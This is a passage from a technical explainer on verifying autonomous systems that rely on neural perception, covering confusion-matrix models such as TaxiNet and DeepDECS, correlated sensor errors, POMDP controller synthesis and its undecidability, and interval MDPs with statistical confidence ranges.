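A tool called FACT includes this uncertainty in the final answer. It takes the counts instead of the probabilities, derives an algebraic formula for the chance of an error in terms of the unknown transition probabilities, and then searches for the smallest and largest values of the formula that are consistent with the counts. But FACT could not get beyond a horizon of four steps in two hours, whereas PRISM, using the point estimates, handled thirty steps in under 0.1 seconds. Even to reach four steps, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to drop the matrix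 cells with no observations, which the section on rare events discusses further. TaxiNet therefore has intervals for only the first few moves, and point estimates alone for longer horizons.

### Designing a controller around an unreliable network

Discarding an image wastes any information it held. DeepDECS, the method presented in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024), keeps the doubtful reports and lets the controller treat them differently. It makes a separate confusion matrix for each result of the check.

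Their main example is a mobile robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. At a waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the robot either waits or proceeds. One of the checks passes a prediction if the network's confidence in it, after calibration, is at least 0.8. On 49,000 test samples, the counts were:

| True situation | Check result | Reported "collision course" | Reported "clear" |
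|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| Collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| Clear | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Clear | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

When the way is clear and the check fails, the network is right only half the time. In the model, the robot is on a collision course in a quarter of encounters. By Bayes' rule, a report of "collision course" is correct about 82% of the time if the check passes and 46% if it fails. Depending on how harmful a delay would be, it may make sense to wait when the check passes and risk proceeding when it fails.

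To find the best rule, Calinescu and colleagues write a Markov chain with four unknown numbers, the probabilities of waiting after each combination of report and check result. Ordinary synthesis on an MDP would not work here, because an MDP strategy sees the true state and would wait whenever a collision was really coming. The team tries every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each probability, which makes $11^4 = 14{,}641$ controllers, and runs PRISM on each. They discard any controller whose probability of a collision-free journey is below 0.9. From the rest, they keep those that no other controller beats on both safety and journey time. They leave the final choice to the robot's owner, who can decide how much time a little extra safety is worth.

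A second check tests whether small changes to the input would change the network's prediction. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check can never make the best available controller worse, because the new controller can always ignore it. Even a check that is reliably wrong would help, since the controller could do the opposite of what it indicates. In practice, the second check added little to the benefit of the first.

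They also compare DeepDECS with a baseline that designs the controller as if every report were true. The baseline's predicted results differed from its controllers' actual results, both for the robot and in a second study of a system that alerts inattentive drivers. In the driver study, none of the baseline's predicted results met the required limits on risk and nuisance.

### What the table takes for granted

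For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent draws from the images the aircraft will encounter, and that the distribution of those images does not change over time. DeepDECS relies on much the same assumptions. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate a change in distribution with an outdoor vision system that was trained in summer and has to work in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, a 2025 follow-up, describes a method that redesigns the controller during operation, using new measurements of an updated network.

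An average over a class can mislead even when the images are representative. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a braking test with an obstacle detector whose success rate varies smoothly with distance, from 0.5 at 35 metres to 0.73 at 25 metres. A model with one row for this whole range uses a probability between those two values, which is too optimistic near 35 metres, where early braking would help most. Narrower classes reduce this problem but contain fewer images each, so the counts become less reliable.

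The TaxiNet model also treats mistakes about position and heading as independent. The main term in the hand calculation, $0.339 \times 0.107$, multiplies the chance of a wrong position by the chance of a wrong heading. But both estimates come from the same image, and a shadow across the taxiway could spoil both at once. If the two rows are right, the first decision is unchanged, and only the link between the mistakes is unknown, the chance of a heading error at the second decision could be anywhere from 0 to about 2.9%. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention the remedy of using a single matrix for pairs of position and heading. It would have 15 rows and 15 columns, and many of its 225 cells would hold few images or none.

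### Mistakes that come in runs

The assumption that matters most for the crossing robot is that, given the true state, each sensor report is independent of the earlier ones. Successive pictures from a moving robot violate this assumption because they show nearly the same scene in the same light through the same lens. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) notes that a perception system may process each frame independently, but the sensor data "is certainly not independent".

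Suppose that low sun shines into the robot's camera on 1% of approaches and that this glare lasts for the whole approach. With glare, each reading misses the person with probability 0.9. To keep the average miss rate at 0.1, the rate without glare must be $(0.1 - 0.01 \times 0.9)/0.99 \approx 0.092$. Within each type of approach, the readings are independent. The probability of three misses is then

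$$0.01 \times 0.9^3 + 0.99 \times 0.092^3 \approx 0.0081,$$

which is eight times the earlier answer of 0.001. The confusion matrix is exactly the same in both cases. About nine in ten of the triple misses now happen in the 1% of approaches with glare.

The error grows if the engineer relies on more readings:

| Readings | Probability that all miss, if independent | Probability that all miss, with glare |
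|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0081 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0035 |

If the pedestrian always steps out, these are also the collision probabilities. If the sensor errors are independent, a fourth reading is enough to meet the delivery company's limit of 0.0001. With glare, the robot would need 44 readings, so a sun shield would be a much better use of the money.

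The figure of 1% for approaches with glare is invented, and the reality could be milder or far worse. With an average miss rate of 0.1, the probability of three misses can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. It is 0.1 if the camera misses either every reading in an approach or none. A confusion matrix cannot narrow this range, however many images go into it.

Published safety calculations make the same assumption. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) defines the probability of a collision in dangerous conditions as $(1 - P_d)^m$, where $P_d$ is the chance of detecting the obstacle in one frame and $m$ is the number of frames before it is too late to avoid the collision. Under this formula, doubling the camera's frame rate reduces a risk of 0.001 to 0.000001, although the extra frames show almost nothing new.

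The TaxiNet guard and DeepDECS have this weakness too. Each image fails the TaxiNet guard with probability 0.179, so in the model ten failures in a row have probability $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. If a smeared lens causes the failures, the next nine images will probably fail as well, and the system will abort far more often than the model predicts. In the DeepDECS model, a robot that waits and looks again gets a new, independent prediction from the network, so waiting may appear more useful than it is.

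Independence is a more plausible assumption for errors from different sensors than for errors in successive frames from one camera. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of at most one safety-critical sensing mistake in a billion hours. Testing the whole system to that standard would take on the order of $10^9$ examples, but if the sensing systems fail nearly independently, testing each separately takes only about $10^5$, because two independent failure rates of about 3 in 100,000 multiply to about one in a billion. Glare plausibly blinds a camera without affecting a radar, but heavy rain might affect both. The independence assumption ought to be tested, since the smaller test is adequate only if it holds.

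### Modelling the runs

One remedy is to make each sensor report depend on the previous one. *PEM* (2023), whose title stands for "perception error model", describes each object as detected or undetected and uses a Markov chain for the changes from frame to frame. For the crossing robot, let $r$ be the probability that a miss is followed by another miss. Three misses in a row then have probability $0.1 \times r^2$, which is 0.001 if $r$ is 0.1 and 0.025 if $r$ is 0.5. An engineer can estimate $r$ by counting pairs of consecutive frames if the test data are recordings of whole approaches rather than shuffled images.

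Long runs of misses matter because most systems can tolerate short ones. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car's tracking software loses a stopped vehicle ahead after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1, the chance that 14 given frames all miss is $10^{-14}$. With the same average rate but a probability $r = 0.9$ that a miss is followed by another, the chance is about 0.025.

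*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car whose perception drops out from time to time as it follows another vehicle. Collisions decrease as the detection rate rises to about 75%, but further improvement makes no difference. The length of the gaps between detections, which a confusion matrix does not record, has a much larger effect.

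Remembering only the last report may still not be enough. In the glare example, the probability of a second miss after a first is about 0.165. A chain fitted to such pairs uses this value after every miss, so it predicts three misses in a row with probability $0.1 \times 0.165^2 \approx 0.0027$, a third of the correct 0.0081. The correct probability of another miss rises from 0.165 after one miss to 0.49 after two and 0.82 after three, because each miss makes glare more likely.

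The better remedy is to include the cause of the errors in the state. The engineer adds a variable for glare, sets it at the start of each approach, and gives the robot one confusion matrix for glare and another for normal light. This at most doubles the number of states, which adds little computation, but it requires enough labelled images taken in glare. If nobody knows how common glare is, the engineer can leave it as a nondeterministic choice, and the worst-case probability of three misses becomes $0.9^3 = 0.729$. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for automated driving, takes a similar view. It treats hazardous mistakes as sequences of frames and lets the formula that links single-frame errors to sequences change with conditions such as rain.

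Some newer methods leave out lasting causes of sensor error. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) allows for uncertainty in every entry of the table, but its model draws a new value for the environment at each time step. Glare that lasts for a whole approach would have to be part of the state in this model too. Some robots now handle the problem in their own software. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) describes a navigation system that records where it saw an object and lowers its confidence in that record when later views don't show the object. The system counts only views that differ enough from one another, so repeated frames of the same glare don't each count as new evidence that the object has gone.

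## Agents that must act on uncertain readings

A confusion matrix models the sensor's errors, but it doesn't specify what the robot does with the readings. If the controller already exists, a Markov chain is enough to compute how well it works. Computing how well the best possible controller could work with the same sensor requires a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is far harder to analyse.

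### Fixed controllers and open choices

TaxiNet's model was a Markov chain because its controller followed a fixed rule. A fixed controller can also have a finite memory. Such a finite-state controller has a set of memory nodes, and in each step the current node and reading determine the action and the next node. Pairing every state of the model with every node again gives a Markov chain. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, note that a program can check this chain in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the controller.

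Suppose the controller is now left open. The path over the crossing is blocked with probability 0.2, and the sensor reports "blocked" or "clear" and is right 90% of the time, whether the path is blocked or clear. After three readings the robot must cross or turn back. The right decision is to cross a clear path and turn back from a blocked one.

If the engineer writes this as an MDP and asks for the highest probability of a right decision, the answer is 1, because an MDP strategy sees the true state. It would still be 1 if the sensor tossed a coin. A real robot does best by following the majority of its readings, which gives

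$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972.$$

The MDP's figure is still useful as a ceiling. No strategy that relies on readings can beat it, so if even the MDP fails a requirement, no controller will meet it. Passing proves nothing about the real robot. (If the open choices belong to an adversary, the same assumption makes the answer too pessimistic, as a later section explains.)

The error is zero when the agent can work out the hidden information from what it has already seen and done. Volk and colleagues change their orchard game so that the players cannot see how much fruit is left on each tree. The best probability of winning stays at 0.63135, because the players can keep count. They then let somebody secretly steal fruit before the game starts. The MDP gives 0.66574, but players who have only their observations can achieve no more than 0.65986.

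### The belief and how to update it

Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a POMDP by adding to the MDP tuple a finite set of observations and a function $obs$ that gives each state one observation. A strategy must choose in the same way after any two histories with the same observations and actions. States with the same observation must also offer the same actions, since otherwise the robot could tell them apart by their available actions.

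Under this definition, each state has exactly one observation, so the model represents noise by including the latest reading in the state. After a reading, the crossing has four possible states, such as "path blocked, sensor reports clear", and the robot observes only the sensor's report.

From its history, the robot can compute a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. If the belief was $b$, the robot took action $a$ and it then observed $o$, the new belief in a state $s'$ with that observation is

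$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} b(s)\,\delta(s,a)(s')}{\sum_{s'' :\, obs(s'') = o}\ \sum_{s} b(s)\,\delta(s,a)(s'')}$$

and the belief in every other state is 0. The numerator is the chance of arriving in $s'$, and the denominator is the chance of observing $o$ at all. This is Bayes' rule. At the crossing, one "clear" reading changes the chance of a blocked path from 0.2 to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.02}{0.74} \approx 0.027,$$

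and a second one changes it to

$$\frac{0.027 \times 0.1}{0.027 \times 0.1 + 0.973 \times 0.9} \approx 0.003.$$

The arithmetic is easier with odds. Each "clear" divides the odds of a blocked path by 9, and each "blocked" multiplies them by 9.

| Readings so far | Odds, blocked to clear | Chance that the path is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Clear | 1 to 36 | 2.7% |
| Clear, clear | 1 to 324 | 0.31% |
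| Clear, clear, clear | 1 to 2,916 | 0.034% |
| Blocked | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Blocked, clear | 1 to 4 | 20% |

These percentages are accurate only if the model is. If the sensor faces the glare described in the previous section and its false alarm rate stays the same, the chance of a blocked path after three "clear" readings is 0.28%, eight times the figure in the table. The path may also become blocked between readings. If a clear path becomes blocked with probability 0.05 before each new reading, the chance that it is blocked after two "clear" readings is 0.9%, and further "clear" readings cannot bring that chance below about 0.66%.

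The update also needs a starting probability, which affects the result. Starting from 0.5 instead of 0.2, the probability after two "clear" readings is 1.2%. A belief therefore can't include a pedestrian whose behaviour has no assigned probability. One alternative is to write a separate MDP for each possibility and look for a single strategy that works in all of them. According to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), most research on such "multiple-environment" models takes this worst-case view.

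### Why memory matters

Memoryless strategies are enough for reaching a goal in an MDP but may be useless in a POMDP. Kwiatkowska and colleagues return to their example of a robot on a six-cell grid and make two of the cells look the same to it. They ask for the highest probability of reaching the goal without entering the hazard. A robot that always goes south on the ambiguous reading, or always goes east, has no chance of succeeding. It can succeed by going east twice, which makes it more likely to be in the second of the two cells, and then going south, so it only needs enough memory to count to two.

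Chakraborty and colleagues give a similar example in which a robot sees the colour of its cell but not its position. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The robot must move right exactly three times, and can then stay safe forever by moving up and down between two cells of different colours. A four-node controller that follows this strategy reaches the safe pair with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

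The belief contains everything useful in the history, so one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. But there are usually infinitely many beliefs. If the robot at the crossing can take any number of readings, the odds can be a quarter of any power of 9, although the path has only two conditions.

A finite controller has to ignore some of these differences. Suppose the robot crosses as soon as "clear" readings lead by two, and turns back as soon as "blocked" readings take the lead. This takes two memory nodes, "level" and "one ahead". Let $x$ be the probability of crossing from "level". On a clear path and on a blocked path respectively,

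$$x = 0.9\,(0.9 + 0.1x) \approx 0.890, \qquad x = 0.1\,(0.1 + 0.9x) \approx 0.011.$$

With more nodes, the robot can let "blocked" readings get further ahead before it turns back:

| Memory nodes | Crosses a clear path | Drives into a blocked path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.0110 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.0122 |
| 4 | 0.9986 | 0.0123 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.0123 |

Adding the third node helps a lot, but the benefit would shrink to almost nothing by the fifth. Even so, no amount of this kind of memory makes the robot safe enough. To meet the delivery company's limit of 0.0001 when a person is in the way, the robot must wait until "clear" readings lead by five, and even that figure assumes the errors are independent.

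### What no program can decide

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no program can take every POMDP and every threshold and always decide correctly whether some strategy exceeds the threshold, if the number of steps is unlimited. The result covers long-run averages, the avoidance of bad states, and total rewards both with and without discounting. (Discounting multiplies the value of a reward by a constant below 1 for each step of delay.)

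Fijalkow and colleagues explain that, without discounting, no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal to within one third for every POMDP. No algorithm can even reliably separate models where this probability is above two thirds from models where it is below one third. For ordinary MDPs, an algorithm can compute the exact probability in polynomial time.

Several related questions do have algorithms:

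| Question, over all strategies that use only observations | Is there an algorithm for every POMDP? |
|---|---|
| Can the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps reach a given value? | Yes |
| Can the agent reach the goal with probability above 0, or with probability 1? | Yes |
| What is the highest expected discounted reward? | To any precision, but not for exact thresholds |
| What is the highest probability of avoiding a bad state for ever? | To any precision, but not for exact thresholds |
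| What is the highest probability of ever reaching the goal? | No, not even approximately |

Some of these questions take far more computation than others. The fixed-horizon question is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably intractable for large models. According to *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009), deciding whether the agent can reach the goal with probability above 0 is easy, but deciding whether it can do so with probability 1 can take time exponential in the size of the model.

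Discounting helps because rewards far in the future contribute almost nothing, so a program can stop after enough steps. The result on avoiding bad states comes from Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2020), in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*. Some intuition for it comes from Chakraborty and colleagues' proof that finite memory is enough for this kind of requirement. A run that stays safe for ever will, with probability 1, reach a belief from which the agent can guarantee safety, so nearly all of a strategy's probability of success comes from runs that reach such a belief within some finite number of steps. Nothing similar holds for goals, which an agent may reach only after arbitrarily long preparation.

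So for the delivery robot, avoiding collisions alone is the easier kind of problem, and the best strategy is to stay at home. If the robot must also get across, the problem becomes the harder one of reaching a goal.

The problem is undecidable for POMDPs in general, but particular models may be much easier. Fijalkow and colleagues found an algorithm for models in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. The crossing is such a model as long as a blocked path stays blocked, but not if the person can walk away unnoticed. The algorithm takes triply exponential time, so for now it is mainly of theoretical interest. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies models in which the agent is certain to learn the full state eventually, and gives exact algorithms for two classes of them. These algorithms decide whether the agent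 can meet a requirement with probability 1, including requirements about what happens infinitely often.

Another solution is to limit the controller's memory in advance. Finding the best deterministic controller with a fixed number of nodes is decidable and NP-complete, as *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) notes. But the engineer has to guess the number of nodes because, according to *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026), finding the smallest sufficient memory is undecidable.

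### Upper and lower bounds

PRISM and Storm return a lower and an upper bound because they cannot guarantee an exact answer. When the aim is to maximise a probability, the lower bound comes from an actual strategy, so an agent could do at least this well. Storm explores beliefs from the initial one until it reaches a limit, and at each belief where it stops, it uses the value of a simple strategy from there on.

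For the upper bound, the tools compute values at a finite grid of beliefs and estimate those in between by averaging. Suppose the crossing robot has no readings left and believes the path is blocked with probability 0.5. Its best chance of deciding correctly is then 0.5. If the grid contains only the two certain beliefs, "blocked" and "clear", the robot always decides correctly at both, so the average is 1. This is the same mistake as in the MDP, because averaging amounts to telling the robot which neighbouring grid belief is correct, and that extra information can only help it.

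A finer grid usually gives a better bound, but not always. For example, the upper bound at belief 1/2 is 2/3 with grid points 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but exactly 0.5 with the coarser grid 0, 1/2 and 1, because that grid includes the belief itself.

PAYNT, a third tool, searches directly for good finite-state controllers. It therefore gives only a lower bound, but the controller it finds is small enough to inspect and run.

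A wide gap between the bounds means that the computation is imprecise, not that the robot is dangerous. The bounds are not a confidence interval either, so the midpoint has no special status. In the three-reading task, a controller that follows only its last reading is right with probability 0.9, and the MDP gives an upper bound of 1. If the company requires 0.95, these bounds leave open whether any controller is good enough, but following the majority of the readings achieves 0.972 and so meets the requirement. If the company requires 0.99, no controller can meet it, and only a lower upper bound can show this. It therefore helps to know which bound is weak before running the computation for longer. Sometimes more time will not help, because in general the bounds may never meet.

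When the query is for the *lowest* collision probability, the upper bound is the one that comes from an actual strategy and the one to compare with a safety limit.

### How large a model the tools can handle

In 2023, Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues tested each tool on a different small navigation problem, with limits of one hour and 32 gigabytes of memory (*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, 2024). PRISM ran out of time or memory when the grid resolution exceeded 11, and Storm ran out of memory when it exceeded 5. PAYNT could not finish with controllers of more than five nodes. Its results improved greatly when the controller was given some memory, but adding more helped much less, as in the crossing example.

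Chakraborty and colleagues have since combined several techniques in a prototype called CPLUS. A planner suggests an action after each history, but it works by simulation and so offers no guarantee. A learning algorithm generalises these suggestions into a finite-state controller, and Storm checks the resulting Markov chain. If the controller fails, Storm returns a set of paths that lead to bad outcomes, and CPLUS searches them for a point where the controller's action differed from the planner's suggestion. The guarantee depends only on the final check, so bad suggestions can waste time but cannot make an unsafe controller pass.

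In their comparison, which had a limit of ten minutes per problem, no tool was best overall. In one problem, a robot must go right 50 times and then down, without being able to tell the cells apart. CPLUS found a controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds, PAYNT found none, and Storm took about a second to find a randomised strategy that always succeeds. In the largest version of a card-guessing game, only Storm produced an answer. On five random grids of 20 by 20 cells, where the robot needed a probability above 0.5 of avoiding the holes, PAYNT solved four and CPLUS solved none.

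On grids of only 25 cells, Storm explored about 18 million beliefs in under four minutes and returned a probability of 0 for staying safe. PAYNT took a few milliseconds to find single-node controllers that stay safe with probability above 0.5. Storm's 0 is a correct lower bound, but it is that low because Storm had no safe strategy to fall back on at the beliefs where it stopped exploring. An engineer who took it as the best the robot could do would have rejected a workable design.

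The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a model is to check. The orchard game with stolen fruit has tens of thousands of states, and Storm's bounds for it agree to five decimal places. The same method fails on the 25-cell grid because each failed move leaves the robot slightly less sure of its position, so the number of possible beliefs grows without limit.

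## Changing environments and probabilities known only within a range

Most of the calculations so far have used exact probabilities, such as a miss rate of 0.1. A real environment can differ from these figures in three ways. First, conditions may vary randomly, and the model may already include this variation. If the engineer has included glare and its probability, the program counts runs with glare. Second, a probability may be fixed but uncertain. For example, a new camera has a single miss rate, but the engineer may know only that it lies between 0.05 and 0.15. Third, a probability may drift because dirt collects on the lens or autumn brings lower sun.

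More data will narrow the probability range for the new camera but will not remove the random variation, since glare will still occur on some days and not others. Only recent data help with drift.

### Leaving the miss rate as a letter

A parametric model has letters in place of some of its probabilities, and the program returns a formula instead of a number. If the crossing robot misses the person with probability $p$ at each reading and the pedestrian always steps out, the collision probability is $p^3$. For a miss rate between 0.05 and 0.15, it lies between

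$$0.05^3 = 0.000125 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.15^3 = 0.003375.$$

The highest miss rate in the range is three times the lowest, but the highest collision probability is 27 times the lowest. By the formula, the delivery company's collision probability limit of 0.0001 requires a miss rate below about 0.046. Every value in the range is above that, so the robot fails regardless of the exact miss rate, and the company has no reason to pay for a more precise measurement.

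A parameter's value can also change which decision is best. *Quantifying Faulty Assumptions in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems* (Carr, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu, 2023) models a car at a crosswalk where a pedestrian moves into or out of the car's path with probability $p$ at each step. If the pedestrian is at the side and the car drives on at once, it gets across safely with probability $1-p$. If it waits until the pedestrian is in front of it and then drives, it succeeds only if the pedestrian moves away in that same step, which has probability $p$. The model offers no better plan than these two, so the best plan switches at $p = 0.5$, and the car needs to know only which side of 0.5 the true value is on. If $p$ is really 0.75 and the car assumes 0.4, it drives on at once and succeeds with probability 0.25 instead of 0.75.

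### Choosing the worst distribution inside the ranges

An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the worst-case calculation as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The agent picks an action, and nature then picks the next-state probabilities, which must lie within the ranges and add up to 1. Interval MDPs are one kind of robust MDP, meaning an MDP with a set of possible transition probabilities. Another kind allows every distribution within a certain total distance of a best estimate, and the multiple-environment models of the previous section are a third.

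Value iteration needs only one extra step. Let $x_s$ be the collision probability from state $s$, and let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of distributions that the ranges allow when the robot takes action $a$ there. The update is

$$x_s \leftarrow \min_{a}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,x_{s'}.$$

If the pedestrian picks the actions instead of the robot, the minimum becomes a maximum.

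Computing the inner maximum takes some care, because the dangerous probabilities cannot all be at their upper limits if the total would then exceed 1. Suppose the robot has missed the person twice and its third reading may also come out blurred. After a blurred image, it takes one last reading, which misses the person with probability at most 0.15.

| Third reading | Allowed range | Worst collision probability afterwards | Nature's choice |
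|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 0.05 to 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Blurred image | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Detection | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0 | 0.75 |

The program first gives every outcome its lower limit. That uses up $0.05 + 0.02 + 0.75 = 0.82$ and leaves 0.18 to distribute, starting with the most dangerous outcome. The miss takes 0.10 and reaches its upper limit. The blurred image could also take 0.10, but only 0.08 remains, so it ends at 0.10 and the detection stays at its lower limit. The new value is

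$$0.15 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.15 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.165.$$

Distributing the 0.18 in the opposite order gives the best case, $0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.051$.

Robust value iteration repeats this step for every state and action in every round. For the original robot, without blurred images, working backwards from "three misses" gives the values 1, 0.15, 0.0225 and 0.003375, which agrees with the formula.

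A lower limit of zero can cause problems. Suppose a robot retries a task until it succeeds, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.6. If the true value is above 0, the robot eventually succeeds with probability 1, but if it is exactly 0, the robot never succeeds. Suilen and colleagues therefore require every transition to be absent or to have a lower limit above zero, although they note that some statistical methods do not need this rule. PRISM and Storm both handle basic interval MDPs, and Storm is stronger for parametric models.

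### Turning counts into ranges

The test set for TaxiNet, the network in the Boeing taxiing study, had only 398 images of an aircraft far to the left of the centre line. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the network classified 101 of them correctly, a rate of 0.254. Hoeffding's inequality turns such a count into a range. If there are $n$ independent trials, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the observed rate is within

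$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true probability. For $n = 398$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is about 0.068, so the 95% range runs from 0.186 to 0.322. Halving the margin would take four times as many images.

Hoeffding's inequality works whatever the true probability is, so its ranges are wider than necessary. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) uses a version of the Wilson score interval, which takes the observed rate into account. For the same 101 images out of 398, it gives 0.212 to 0.300. The difference matters more for rare mistakes. For the position mistake that TaxiNet made in 4 of 2,693 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.028, about seven times the earlier figure of 0.0038.

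A guarantee for the whole model also requires every range to contain the true value. TaxiNet's two confusion matrices have 34 cells in total. If each cell's range has a 5% chance of missing the true value, an average of 1.7 of the 34 ranges will miss it. If the errors are also independent, the chance that all 34 ranges are correct is 17%.

The usual remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the cells, so that each range has a $0.05/34 \approx 0.0015$ chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of these chances, 5%. For the 398 images, the margin grows from 0.068 to 0.095. Because of the logarithm in the formula, the margin grows slowly as the number of transitions increases, and would be only 0.148 with a million transitions.

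An engineer can recover some of this loss by pooling counts. If the crossing robot's camera has the same miss rate at all three readings, the engineer can combine the three sets of test images into one count. This gives a narrower range, and the overall confidence has to cover only one unknown instead of three. But pooling is wrong if the miss rate depends on distance. These formulas also assume independent images, so if the 398 images came from a single video, the correct range would be wider.

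### When several states share one unknown

In an interval MDP, the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary within their intervals independently of those for other states and actions. Researchers call this assumption rectangularity because the possible values of two independent unknowns fill a rectangle when plotted against each other. If the two unknowns are really the same number, only the points on a diagonal line across the rectangle are possible.

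Suppose a failure occurs when a sensor fires at one moment but not at the next, and the probability of firing, $p$, is between 0.3 and 0.7. If $p$ is the same at both moments, the failure probability is $p(1-p)$, which is between 0.21 and 0.25. The range widens to 0.09–0.49 if $p$ can be chosen independently at each moment. The maximum occurs when $p$ is 0.7 at the first moment and 0.3 at the second, which gives $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$.

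The same assumption makes no difference for the crossing robot. A higher miss rate is worse for it at every reading, so the worst case is 0.15 each time, whether or not the readings share a miss rate. The assumption causes a problem only when a high value is bad in one state and good in another.

Independent choices are the right model if the states have separate unknowns, such as miss rates at 10 and 30 metres that come from different test images, or if the probability can drift between states. Suilen and colleagues cite a related result that in an interval MDP without a deadline, the worst case is the same whether nature must keep its first choice for a given state and action or may choose again at each visit. One calculation therefore covers both a fixed unknown and a drifting one, as long as the drift stays inside the range. This is not true in general if the agent sees only observations.

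Choosing the probabilities independently makes the results too pessimistic to be useful when one fixed cause affects many states in opposite ways. If a failure requires the sensor to fire and then not fire five times in a row, the worst-case probability is about 0.001 for a single $p$ and 0.028 for independent choices. An engineer might reject a good design because the analysis lets the sensor's reliability change at every step, always in the harmful direction.

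Rectangularity can also hide a better strategy. In the crosswalk example, suppose that $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Driving on at once and waiting each guarantee a success probability of only 0.4. If the car tosses a fair coin to decide between them, it succeeds with probability $0.5(1-p) + 0.5p = 0.5$ for every value of $p$. In an interval MDP, the coin toss also guarantees only 0.4, because $p$ can be 0.6 when the car drives on and 0.4 when it waits.

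Dropping the rectangularity assumption makes the calculation much harder. According to Suilen and colleagues, evaluating a given strategy takes polynomial time for rectangular models with convex ranges, but is NP-hard in general without rectangularity. A practical compromise is to split the range of $p$ into pieces and run the interval calculation on each. For the sensor that must fire and then not fire, using two pieces reduces the bound from 0.49 to 0.35, and using four reduces it to 0.30.

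### Separate models for bright and dark

As with glare, separate confusion matrices for known conditions are better than one wide range of probabilities. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. The network gets the heading right in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. In the dark, when the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight, the network outputs a left heading more often than the correct one. The paper also uses a single matrix for pairs of position and heading, the remedy mentioned earlier.

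They define a scenario as a lighting condition that lasts 20 time steps. The table gives the worst-case probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far during two scenarios in a row. The aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9, and may otherwise start anywhere on the taxiway.

| Lighting | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
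| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled images | 0.307 |

The pooled model redraws the lighting at every step, in proportion to the bright and dark images in the test set. Its result is ten times too high for an aircraft in steady bright light and little more than half the correct figure for one in steady darkness. Darkness followed by bright light is worse than the reverse, probably because the network cannot correct a bad starting position until the light improves. The gap widens to 0.371 against 0.570 if the aircraft may start near the line with any heading.

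To combine scenarios, Watson and colleagues first summarise each one. The summary lists, for every starting state, the probability $b$ of an error during the scenario and the probabilities $A$ of ending in each of the safe states. For two scenarios in a row, the error probabilities are

$$b_1 + A_1 b_2,$$

that is, the chance of failing in the first plus the chance of surviving it and failing in the second. In a small example with two safe states, the error probabilities are 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second. From the first state, the system ends in the first state again with probability 0.6 and in the second with probability 0.2. Running the scenario twice from the first state therefore fails with probability $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.34$. The program computes each summary once and can then combine the summaries in any order with little extra work. The TaxiNet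 summaries took about 80 seconds, whereas PRISM needed about 480 seconds to analyse one fixed sequence of 64 bright scenarios directly.

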